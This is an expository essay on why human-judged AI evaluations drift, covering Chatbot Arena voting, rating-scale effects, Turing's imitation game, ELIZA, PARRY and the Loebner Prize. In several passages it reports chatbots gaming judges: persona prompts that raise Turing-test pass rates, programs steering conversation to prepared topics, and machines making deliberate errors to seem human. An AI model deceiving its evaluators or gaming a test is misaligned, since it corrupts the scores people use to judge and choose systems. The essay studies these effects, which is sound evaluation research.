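# How human-judged AI evaluations drift as judges adapt and their standards change

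## What a human verdict on an AI system depends on

Many evaluations of artificial intelligence rely on human judges, who may be contest interrogators, paid raters or visitors to a website. The judges chat with an unseen partner and decide whether it is a person, or they decide whether something a machine has produced is any good, and researchers combine these verdicts into a score. Developers use such scores to check whether something has gone wrong in a new release, and buyers use them to choose a product. But judges learn from experience, come to expect more and are replaced by others, while developers tune their systems to please them. A score can therefore change even when the system's underlying ability has not.

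Chatbot Arena is a public website, opened in 2023, where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous language models side by side, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined the site's public voting log and found fourteen pairs of models that visitors had judged at least fifty times in mid-2023 and at least fifty times again in 2024. All the models were frozen versions, which their makers do not change. Voters rejected both answers 15.5% of the time in the earlier period and 23.3% in the later one, and the share rose for every pair. The voters did not know which models they were judging, so a fading reputation cannot explain the increase.

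### Three ways to ask a person

In the oldest form of human-judged evaluation, the judge tries to tell a person from a machine. In the experiment described in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen gave each judge a split screen with a human on one side and a language model on the other. The judge typed to both for five minutes and then had to say which was the human. The human the judge talks to in such a test is called the confederate. The pass rate of a confederate or a model is the share of conversations in which judges take it for a person.

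Rating on a scale is the standard method in speech research. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) played listeners one clip at a time, told them that the voice was synthetic, and asked them to rate each clip's overall quality on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The mean opinion score is the average rating, with the steps numbered from 1 to 5.

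Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, asks visitors to choose between two outputs. Its guide *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, which the company updated in November 2026, still describes much the same routine, in which a visitor enters one prompt, reads two anonymous responses, and votes before seeing the models' names. A formula then infers each model's strength from its wins and losses for a public leaderboard.

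These forms involve two kinds of judgment. In a relative verdict, the judge chooses between two outputs seen together. In an absolute verdict, the judge measures one output against a standard held in mind, as when a listener gives a voice four out of five. Arena's ballot mixes the two, because "left is better" is relative while "both are bad" is absolute. The site, which called itself LMArena for a while, told visitors they might sometimes find that both responses "aren't up to your standards", so the standard was each visitor's own. Turing tests also come in both kinds. A judge with two partners on a split screen makes a relative choice, while a judge who talks to a single partner must call it human or machine using only a remembered idea of human conversation.

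### A model of a verdict

Chen and colleagues write the Arena vote down as a simple rule. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the judge perceives them, and let r be the judge's acceptance threshold, the quality an answer must reach before the judge will call it acceptable. Then:

- if max(q_a, q_b) < r, the vote is "both are bad";
- otherwise the better answer wins, so A wins when q_a > q_b.

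The rule leaves out ties. Suppose answer A has a perceived quality of 6 out of 10 and answer B has 5. A judge whose threshold is 5.5 votes for A. A judge whose threshold is 6.5 votes "both are bad", even though the answers are the same and A is still better. A third judge, whose threshold is 4.5, finds both answers acceptable and also votes for A. Because any threshold below 6 produces the same vote, a judge's standards can rise considerably before the recorded votes change.

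With many judges, the effect is gradual. If a hundred voters have thresholds spread evenly between 2 and 7, the twenty with thresholds above 6 reject both answers and the other eighty vote for A. If every threshold then rises by half a point, thirty voters reject both and seventy vote for A. A's share of the vote falls by ten percentage points, although B gains no votes.

As Chen and colleagues point out, the rule for relative verdicts does not by itself protect them from a moving threshold. A higher threshold also changes which comparisons end in a choice. Imagine 80 easy questions on which the stronger model wins 60% of the choices and 20 hard ones on which it wins 90%. Overall it wins 66%. If judges become strict enough to reject both answers to every hard question, only the easy ones are left and the stronger model's share drops to 60%, though nobody has changed their mind about which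 answer is better. The argument that relative verdicts are stable rests instead on a line of psychology that goes back to L. L. Thurstone in 1927: a judge who sees two things together does not need a remembered standard, so drift in that standard has little effect on the verdict. This is an empirical claim about people and needs to be checked each time.

Absolute verdicts also do not show progress below the threshold. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI models on tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI, by the standards they apply to human employees. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. A model could improve from 30% to 65% on such work without getting any more tasks accepted, and then a small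 further gain, or a slightly more lenient manager, could get many accepted at once.

### What can move a score

When human verdicts on an AI system change, the first explanation to consider is that the system itself has changed. This is sometimes correct, because companies update models while keeping the same product name. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 releases of ChatGPT's underlying model and found that they behaved differently on a number of tasks.

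The verdict also depends on the question. A harder question lowers both q_a and q_b, and a very easy one tends to bring them level. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade the difficulty of the questions in 3,000 Arena votes from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions graded 0 as on the rest. The chance of a draw was almost unrelated to how close the two models were in the rankings, which is a problem for a rating system that treats a draw as evidence of equal strength. If visitors switch from asking about capital cities to asking for working software, the pattern of votes will change even if the models and everyone's standards stay the same.

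A verdict also depends on how carefully the judge looks. Perceived quality is what the judge notices, so closer scrutiny of the same answer can lower q while r stays the same. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an example from a benchmark in which human evaluators compare AI work on freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. One project called for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model. A judge who only glances at the picture will perceive much higher quality than one who opens the 3D file.

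The result of a Turing test depends partly on the judge. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by an AI, and in some trials asked which was the AI's. They scored the judges with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a judge can tell two things apart, with zero for guessing) from criterion (a lean towards one response whatever the evidence). Human judges had a sensitivity of 1.36 against GPT-4 and only 0.77 against its successor, GPT-5. Most of the evidence was still in GPT-5's text, but the human judges were not using it. A simple statistical classifier, using a dozen features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, could separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4. GPT-5 itself reached a sensitivity of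 2.09 as a judge. A judge's criterion can also affect the verdict. GPT-4, when it acted as judge, had a marked tendency to pick whichever answer came first.

A higher threshold and closer scrutiny are both forms of judge drift, a change over time in the verdict that the same or comparable judges would give on the same output. Judges can also become more lenient. Chen and colleagues mention an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply over the years without a matching improvement in the work.

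Composition change moves the average verdict because different people are judging, even if nobody has changed their mind. It can produce the same curve as a change in judges' standards. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 language models, and calculated separate rankings by age, ethnicity and politics. Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came second among Britons aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. If older people became a larger share of a website's British voters, Magistral would fall on its leaderboard even if no voter's opinion changed.

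An output's score also depends on the other outputs judged with it, and this effect is clearest on rating scales. Cooper and Yamagishi took an old listening test of 187 speech systems, including natural recordings, and had new listeners rate only the better ones, in smaller and smaller groups. In the original test, none of the top eleven had received a single 1 out of 5. When the new listeners heard only those eleven, they gave many 1s, and the system that came last lost 1.28 points. People stretch the scale to fit what they are rating, but not completely. High marks remained more common than low ones, so the listeners kept some sense of absolute quality. A drop of more than a point on a five-point scale would normally be read as a serious decline in quality, but these recordings came from the same collection as in the original test.

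Finally, developers can tailor a system's output to the judges. Gaming means raising a score by exploiting how judges or the scoring rules work, without a matching gain in what the score is meant to measure. In the San Diego experiment, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had a persona prompt (instructions to play a particular kind of person and write as that person would) and 36% of the time without one. Whether that was gaming is a question of validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, describes as whether a test captures the phenomenon it intends to capture. The 37-point rise was gaming if the Turing test is meant to measure intelligence, but a real gain if it is meant to measure how humanlike a system can seem, which is closer to Bergen's reading.

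Relative verdicts offer no general protection against gaming. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) compared side-by-side choices with scores given to one answer at a time, using LLM judges, which are language models that grade outputs in place of people. It reports that adding an irrelevant but attractive feature to an answer changed the choices much more often than the scores. Human judges may behave differently, but the result is a warning against expecting side-by-side choice to solve every problem. It may resist a drifting standard but be more easily swayed by irrelevant features.

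### Why a score history is not enough

Many of these causes are hard to tell apart because they have the same visible effect. The table applies the verdict rule to the earlier example, in which A has quality 6, B has quality 5 and the threshold is 5.5.

| What happened | q_a | q_b | r | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | A wins |
| Both systems got worse | 5 | 4 | 5.5 | Both are bad |
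| The questions got harder | 5 | 4 | 5.5 | Both are bad |
| The judge looked closer and found more flaws | 5 | 4 | 5.5 | Both are bad |
| The judge's threshold rose | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | Both are bad |
| A stricter judge took over | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | Both are bad |
| Better rivals shifted the judge's idea of normal | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | Both are bad |
| B's developer tuned its answers to the judge's taste | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | B wins |

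A voting log keeps only the last column. Even the final row is ambiguous, because B would also win if it had actually improved. Published scores are ambiguous in the same way. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the speech system Tacotron 2 had a mean opinion score of 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. They think tougher competition in the later tests may be part of the reason, but the listeners, sentences and training data also differed, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed to the drop of a point and a half.

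The cleanest way to separate these influences is to save an output and have people judge it blind, repeatedly, over months or years. Using a saved output rules out changes to the system, a harder question or a retuned answer. Hiding the output's origin removes the effect of reputation. Bringing back the same people each time rules out changes in who is judging, and keeping the surrounding items the same rules out the effect of rivals. With all of these held fixed, any remaining change in the verdict comes from the judges.

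The fourteen Arena pairs only come close to this. The model versions were fixed and the names hidden, but visitors wrote new prompts each time and the models wrote new answers. The log contains neither the prompts nor the answers, and it identifies voters only by a code derived from a network address, which several people may share. Chen and colleagues tested the rival explanations one by one on the much larger log that includes those pairs, and concluded that the voters themselves had grown harsher. Their data cannot show whether those voters had raised their thresholds or had learned to spot more mistakes. To distinguish the two, they suggest using answers with known flaws. If judges catch more of the flaws than they used to, they are looking harder. If they catch the same flaws but reject more answers, they have raised their thresholds.

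## 1950 to 1979: Turing's forecast and the first people fooled by chatbots

The idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with what he called the imitation game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's questions in typed messages. The interrogator tries to identify the woman, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

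This standard sets no fixed pass rate. If men fool the interrogator in 40% of games, a machine has to do so in about 40% as well, and if men are bad at the game, the machine's task is easier. Later in the paper, Turing gives the woman's part to a man. Most later tests have dropped the question of sex and asked the judge to find the human.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The machine would then win at least 30% of the time. This was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, but many people have mistaken the 30% for the test's pass mark. Turing was much less hopeful about a test with no questions barred. On BBC radio in 1952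 he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in one, as Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

Turing also predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He had opened the paper by refusing to settle the matter from the ordinary meaning of "think", since that would amount to an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He proposed the game as a better-defined substitute. But the interrogator belongs to the same public whose opinions he expected to change. In 1950, a fluent reply about a sonnet was good evidence that a person had typed it, but it is hardly any evidence to an interrogator who believes that machines can discuss sonnets.

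Turing thought people expected little of machines because the thousands they had seen were all ugly and built for some narrow purpose. A few years earlier, when hardly anyone had heard of digital computers, people had disbelieved even a bare description of what they could do. He was answering critics who said that no machine would ever be kind or fall in love, but the point also applies to interrogators, and one of his sample exchanges may exploit it. The hidden player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. This helps only against an interrogator who expects computers to be accurate.

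### The jury of 1952

In January 1952 the BBC recorded a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In the transcript, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), Turing replaces the single interrogator with a jury, whose members should not be experts on machines. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of them. The jury judges many times, and sometimes the hidden party really is a man, so jurors cannot rely on answering "machine" every time. They question one party at a time, so they judge each on its own rather than comparing two. IEEE Spectrum reports that Turing let the machine use "all sorts of tricks" to seem human and let the jurors ask anything.

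The rule against experts has some merit, because an engineer who knows how a program works can ask the one question that makes it fail, and nobody questions a new acquaintance that way. But the rule also makes the jurors' ignorance part of the test. A machine might pass because it talks like a person or because the jurors do not know what to ask, and the vote count would be the same in either case.

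The rule also does not keep the jurors' ignorance constant. It excludes people who know much more about machines than most, and what most people know changes. A schoolchild who uses a chatbot for homework would have counted as an expert in 1952, so choosing juries by the same rule seventy years apart would produce two different tests.

### ELIZA

The first well-known program to fool people was ELIZA. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it in the early 1960s as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024). It was not an attempt at Turing's game. The program, which Weizenbaum describes in *ELIZA* (1966), works mostly by rearranging the user's own words, following rules kept in a separate script. The best-known script, which he calls DOCTOR in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), makes the program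 respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who reflects patients' statements back to them.

Weizenbaum works through the case of a user who types "You are very helpful":

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords and swaps certain words as it goes. The keyword here is "you", which becomes "I", so the sentence is now "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the decomposition rules attached to that keyword, one after another. Each is a template for splitting a sentence into parts. The first needs the words "I remind you of" and fails. The second needs "I are", with any number of words on either side, and it matches. The fourth and last part of the split sentence is "very helpful".
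3. It takes a reassembly rule attached to the matching template. This one consists of the words "What makes you think I am" followed by the fourth part.
4. It prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

Each time the template matches again, the program uses the next reassembly rule on the list, so it goes through all of them before repeating one. It doesn't use the meaning of "helpful", so a nonsense word would work just as well. If a sentence has several keywords, the program uses the one with the highest rank. Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, so he ranked it above "I". Given "I know everybody laughed at me", the program asks who the user is thinking of.

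When the program finds no keyword in the user's input, it usually prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or "I see", but occasionally it reuses something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program stores a reworked copy of that sentence for this purpose. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions early on that a boyfriend prompted the visit, and at the end types only "Bullies". That input contains no keyword, so the program prints a seemingly insightful question, made from the stored sentence, about whether this has anything to do with the boyfriend.

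The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about fifty keywords. With so few, people in most conversations would soon realize they were talking to a program. He chose the psychiatric interview because one party can act as if they knew almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, whereas the same reply from a travel agent would be baffling.

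The patient supplies the missing intelligence. Weizenbaum thought that people do this in all conversation. They start with generous assumptions about the speaker and explain away whatever does not fit, and an obscure reply can even raise their opinion of the speaker. They abandon these assumptions only when their explanations become too elaborate or contradict each other.

Some of Weizenbaum's subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He called this a striking form of Turing's test and asked what experimental design would make the test rigorous, but he did not report how many people had tried the program or how many it had fooled. He concluded that the illusion of understanding is easy to create and maintain. This worried him because people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output.

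Weizenbaum hoped that explaining how ELIZA worked would change how people judged it. He wrote that once people understand a program, its magic crumbles, and they move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users' sense of intimacy with ELIZA persisted after he had told them how it worked. His secretary insisted that he leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. She had watched him build it over many months, so she is very unlikely to have mistaken it for a person. The tendency to read understanding into a program's output, now known as the ELIZA effect, can evidently persist even when people know what the program is. Asking people whether they feel understood is therefore a different test from asking whether they are talking to a machine.

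*Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* recounts how researchers later found ELIZA's source code, with the DOCTOR script attached, in Weizenbaum's archive at MIT. In principle, new judges can still talk to the same program, and some Turing tests of the 2020s have used a version of ELIZA as a baseline. But researchers can't compare these results with the 1960s, because they have no count of how many people ELIZA fooled then.

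### PARRY and the psychiatrists

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist working in Stanford's computer science department, did count. His group built PARRY, a program that simulates a paranoid patient. It classifies whatever the interviewer types as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, adjusts three variables labelled fear, anger and mistrust, and picks a reply from a list that suits the result. A strong version expresses delusions about the Mafia, while a weak version only hints at suspicion.

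*A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) describes the first test, in which eight psychiatrists each interviewed the program and a real patient diagnosed with paranoia by teletype. The researchers did not tell the psychiatrists about the program, though some of them suspected that the computer was doing more than passing on messages. A team member corrected misspellings in the questions sent to the program, but not in those sent to the human patients. After every reply, the psychiatrists rated the paranoia in that reply and in the patient overall from 0 to 9. The team also mailed transcripts to 105 randomly chosen psychiatrists, and 33 returned ratings.

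In the final ratings, 20 of the 41 judges scored the human patient as more paranoid, 15 scored the program as more paranoid, and 6 scored them equally. Colby and colleagues took this as support for their claim that the program was a good simulation. But the near-even split combines opposite results for two versions of the program. Judges who saw the strong version rated it more paranoid than the human by 11 to 2, while judges who saw the weak version rated it less paranoid by 18 to 4, so neither version matched the patient closely. Colby's group reported this difference and welcomed it as evidence that they could control how ill the program seemed. The test also had not asked the judges to spot a machine.

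In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients ...*, Colby and Hilf (1972) sent 100 psychiatrists a pair of transcripts, told them that one of the patients was a computer model, and asked which. Forty-one replied and 21 were right, or 51%. Since critics might object that psychiatrists know little about computers, Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery. Sixty-seven replied and 32 were right, or 48%. Both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the samples were small. The true rate could have been as high as 66% among psychiatrists and 60% among computer scientists, so the test could easily have missed a modest ability to tell patient from model.

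Paranoia excuses odd replies, much as the therapist's role does for ELIZA, and the tape-recorded comments from the 1971 interviews support this objection. When one psychiatrist asked why the patient had brought up the underworld, the program answered with a question, which the psychiatrist took for the evasiveness typical of paranoia. The psychiatrist later asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, and the program replied that no one had any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this did not follow, and suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly.

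In their defence, Colby and colleagues argued that paranoia is not a label for just any strange behaviour, because psychiatrists agree on it 85–95% of the time. The judges who read transcripts also received one from a patient who was not paranoid, and nearly all their ratings of it were zero, so the teletype alone did not make people look ill. The program also had to fail in particular ways to pass as paranoid. When early versions gave too many irrelevant replies, three clinicians diagnosed brain damage, and the team traced the trouble to the way the program handled language. This does not fully answer the objection, because brain damage is also a medical excuse for failing to understand the question.

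Colby and Hilf conceded that ideal judges might be experts in both psychiatry and computing who would conduct the interviews themselves. The 1971 program would not pass such a test.

### What the judge expects

In the 1972 experiment, nobody who knew about the program could question it. The researchers had not told the psychiatrists who conducted the interviews that one of the patients was a simulation, and the people who read the transcripts could not ask it anything. Colby's group arranged this deliberately because they had learned that a judge who knows a program is involved asks questions designed to expose it and neglects the patient's symptoms. That is a nuisance in a study of paranoia, but it also means that one sentence in the judges' instructions can decide how hard it is to test whether people can recognise a machine.

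Knowing about computers seems to have made less difference by itself. The computer scientists did no better than the psychiatrists on the same transcripts, although a gap of ten points or more could go undetected in samples of this size. If expertise helps, it may be mainly because experts know what to ask, and Turing's rule against experts would then matter most in live conversation.

Judges also have expectations about how people behave. In informal experiments, Colby and colleagues found that when a human joked or ignored the usual rules of an interview, ordinary judges could not distinguish that person from a program with a limited grasp of language. A machine can therefore pass a Turing test more easily when the humans it is compared with behave strangely.

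Whether a judge calls a reply human depends on what else the judge thinks could have produced it. Most of the psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY could explain a strange answer only by the patient's illness. Those who read the transcripts in 1972 knew that a machine could also produce such answers, and about half of them picked the wrong patient.

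## 1991 to 2019: the Loebner Prize, its judges and the chatbots' tricks

Unlike the readers of PARRY's transcripts, the judges in the Loebner Prize contests could question their partners directly and knew that some were machines. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, promised $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test, and a smaller sum each year for the entrant that seemed most human. The contest ran from 1991 to 2019, and nobody won the large prize, as *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) notes.

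### Boston, 1991

The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, was one of the referees and described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The prize committee, which included ELIZA's author Joseph Weizenbaum, found judges through a newspaper job advertisement that required little more than an ability to type. Like Turing in 1952, the committee wanted people with no special knowledge of computers.

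Forty people applied to be judges, according to Seibel's *Turing Test, Etc* (1992). At an interview meant to check that they were comfortable chatting by computer, applicants chatted with ELIZA on a laptop that wasn't connected to anything. Afterwards, over half said they had been talking to a person. Several of those who became judges later told the organisers that the contest programs had disappointed them after ELIZA, so the interview had also changed what they expected from a chatbot.

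The committee knew that no program could cope with free conversation, so it gave each terminal a single topic, such as Burgundy wines or dry martinis. Judges also had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The committee and the referees tried to define natural conversation as what one might say to a stranger in the next seat on a plane. A judge could ask whether Washington has any zoos, but asking whether it is bigger than a breadbasket counted as a trick. A question about marmosets in the Washington zoo seemed natural enough, though one referee thought it strayed from the topic of Washington.

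Each judge ranked the terminals from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were humans. The ranking decided the prize, and the line showed how many judges each program had fooled. The organisers had told the judges to expect at least two humans and at least two programs. They had planned for four human confederates, but rented computers failed and only two could take part. The resulting delay also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. With only two humans left, a judge who put one of them on the computer side had to put a program on the human side to reach the minimum of two. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who ran the contest, said this could have forced only two of the mistakes.

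The two humans ranked highest. PC Therapist, by Joseph Weintraub, ranked third overall and first among the six programs. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges classified it as human. An entry by PARRY's creator, Kenneth Colby, fooled two judges and a program simulating a seven-year-old fooled one, so 8 of the 60 verdicts on programs were wrong. PC Therapist's 50% was well above the 30% that Turing had forecast for the end of the century, but Turing's interrogators could ask about anything.

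Some judges made the opposite mistake. Cynthia Clay, a writer who had chosen Shakespeare as her topic, knew so much about the plays that one judge decided she couldn't be human. Shieber says that three judges took her for a computer, while Seibel and Epstein say two. In 1991, some judges still saw knowing too much as a sign of a computer.

One of the judges, Rose-Ann San Martino, told Seibel that she had treated every partner as "human until proven computer". Her first partner was Clay, and San Martino could not decide about her because she had no idea how well a computer could talk. Judging became easier after she talked with the simulated seven-year-old, which twice produced the line "acts are the way we make changes". She learned to look for repeated answers and unanswered questions. She might have judged Clay differently if Clay had been her last partner.

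### Shieber's criticism and Loebner's reply

At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. The rules forbade this as trickery, and they also forbade his second suggestion, asking the same question several times. The topic protected PC Therapist further, because whimsical conversation is really a style, and nonsensical replies fit it. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse", after the program whose irrelevant replies psychiatrists could attribute to paranoia. He thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win.

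Shieber objected mainly to holding the contest at all. He argued that a technology prize works when its purpose is clear and the task lies just beyond what people can already do. His example was the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which a British engineer established in 1959 and an American team won in 1977. He imagined a similar prize in Leonardo da Vinci's time, awarded annually for the highest flight. The first winner has springs on his shoes, and everyone else builds bigger springs because a year is too short to invent the aerofoil. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress. Epstein had said much the same about conversation programs after the Boston contest.

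Shieber thought research on language had advanced since ELIZA, but in ways that an annual contest could not detect. If he was right, the contest had the reverse of the problem with Chatbot Arena's unchanged models, because scores could stay the same even as the field advanced. He also thought that limiting the topic hadn't made the task any simpler, because conversation wanders. For example, someone asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees could not agree whether the question was about Shakespeare. Shieber wanted the prize money to go to important discoveries that experts would choose. At the second contest, in December 1992, the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the same strategy.

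Loebner replied in the same journal that his first aim was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades but never held. He said many questions about how to run it would come up only in practice. He insisted on an award every year so that contestants would compete with each other rather than with someone's idea of a perfect program, and he thought primitive winners would encourage others to enter. He also argued that an early attempt to fly with springs might have taught people about stress and strain and made coach travel less painful.

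Loebner also expected the contest to "serve as a tool to measure the state of the art" (quoted in Hutchens, 1997, *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*). This was harder to defend, because an annual first place shows which entrant was best that year, but not whether it was better than last year's winner. Comparing years would have required a score that meant the same thing each time, but the organisers kept changing the rules.

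### How the rules changed the score

| Contest | Judges | Conversation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 10 members of the public | One topic, about 7 minutes | 5 of 10 judges took the best program for a human |
| 1993 | 8 people from the media | One topic, 10 minutes and then 8 | 5 of 8 judges took one of the humans for software |
| 1995 | People from the computer industry | Any topic | Programs did considerably worse than before |
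| 2003 | 9 judges | Any topic, 5 minutes | Best program 1.928 out of 5, best human 3.867 |
| 2008 | 12 judges | A human and a program side by side, 5 minutes | 3 of 12 judges took the best program for the human |
| 2019 | The public, plus a selected jury | Programs only, and everyone knew it | Votes for the favourite chatbots |

In 1995 the organisers lifted the restriction on topics and let judges ask trick questions or type nonsense. Loebner called the old restriction a "horrible rule" in a letter to Salon (2003). Jason Hutchens, a programmer who won in 1996, reports that the programs did much worse under the new rule. But all the 1995 judges worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists. No panel of ordinary people tried the new rule that year, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the rule and how much from the judges' greater knowledge of computers.

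At the 2003 contest in Guildford, nine judges chatted with each hidden partner for five minutes and rated it from 0 to 5, where 5 meant "definitely human". According to ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test*, the winning program, Jabberwock, averaged 1.928, close to the boundary between "definitely" and "probably" a machine. The better of the two humans averaged only 3.867, which the contest's key treated as undecided. Suspicious judges can give both humans and programs lower scores on such a scale. Ranking the partners would have hidden this effect, since the humans could still have come first.

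By 2008 each judge was comparing a human and a program on a split screen, so the verdict was relative instead of absolute. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, cite their own earlier work as evidence that this paired test is harder for machines than a test with one conversation at a time. The 2008 winner, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve judges. With so few judges, its true success rate could have been from about 5% to 57%.

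The time allowed also varied. Judges had more than twenty minutes per pair from 2004 to 2007, five minutes in 2008 and 2009, and twenty-five from 2010, the year Bruce Wilcox's program Suzette won. A longer conversation gives a judge more chances to notice a contradiction or a repeated joke, so it should lower the pass rate even if the judges have learned nothing.

Occasionally two panels judged the same programs. In 2011 the organisers added four junior judges to the usual panel. The adults ranked Wilcox's new program, Rosette, first of the four finalists and a program called Tutor last. The juniors put Tutor joint first and Rosette last. The two panels largely agreed in 2013, so the 2011 reversal may have been partly chance, but it shows how much a ranking by four people can depend on who they are.

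The last contest, held in Swansea in 2019, had no hidden humans. Over four days, visitors, including schoolchildren, chatted with seventeen programs that they knew to be programs and voted for the ones they liked, as did a selected jury. Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won, as it had in each of the three previous years. Because the voters were choosing a favourite rather than trying to detect a machine, as earlier judges had, the contest no longer produced a pass rate to compare with earlier years.

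### When the humans seemed like machines

A Turing test includes real people for comparison, and some of those in the Loebner contests did not convince the judges that they were human. At the 1993 contest, reported in Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1993), five of the eight judges mistook a person discussing abortion for a program. The transcripts show that they did so because this person gave short answers, contradicted them and then announced that it had all been a deception. Two judges also thought that a person writing about martial arts in shaky English was a program.

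In 2001 a judge told a conversation partner that it was making mistakes and asked if it was feeling all right. The partner, a human, answered "I need oil". De Aenlle (2001), in *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges*, reports that one judge, a student, Lisa Jamieson, wondered whether the humans were imitating computers to mislead her. A judge who suspects this can no longer treat a robotic answer as good evidence that the partner is a computer.

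The following year Robby Garner, who had won the prize as a programmer in 1998 and 1999, took part as a human and came eighth out of ten, behind six of the eight programs. The organiser, Neil Bishop, told LA Weekly that some humans scored well below the programs every year, although their instructions were simply to be themselves and talk as they would in a chat room.

Confederates could also do unusually well. The person ranked most human in 1994 credited the result to being irritable, obnoxious and openly rude, according to an account Hutchens read. Brian Christian, a confederate in 2009, says in Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?* that he filled his replies with personal details and paid as much attention to style as to content. No judge took him for a computer. In a paired test, a program's pass rate can therefore fall if the organisers recruit more people like Christian and fewer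 like Garner, even when the program and the judges stay the same.

### How the tricks worked

Programmers learned what judges would say by collecting conversations. Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University entered a program known as Julia in the first three contests and described it in *CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test* (1994). He developed it over four years, relying heavily on constant contact with people in TinyMUDs, online worlds where players moved around and talked by typing. Julia logged in like any other player but did not have to seem human there. *A peek at Julia's implementation* describes how it let players see it stop to save its map when it was not in "Turing mode".

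A program has prepared replies for only a few subjects, so its programmer wants the judge to stay on them. Mauldin's 1993 entry, whose topic was pets, responded to a judge's mention of a crazy cat by saying that it had two cats. When the judge moved on to snakes, the program replied that cat people are very self-assured. Having the program ask questions also helps, because the judge can't ask questions while answering them.

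Thomas Whalen, who won in 1994, built his program around the story of a cleaner who worked nights and hardly read, and so had an excuse for knowing nothing about the news or evening television. The cleaner was in trouble at work over a stolen radio. Whalen had written answers about this and hoped that judges would ask. But in 1995 judges could discuss any topic, and they preferred to raise their own. When one of them objected to the program's bad language, it answered "I don't know", "Huh?" and "Beats me".

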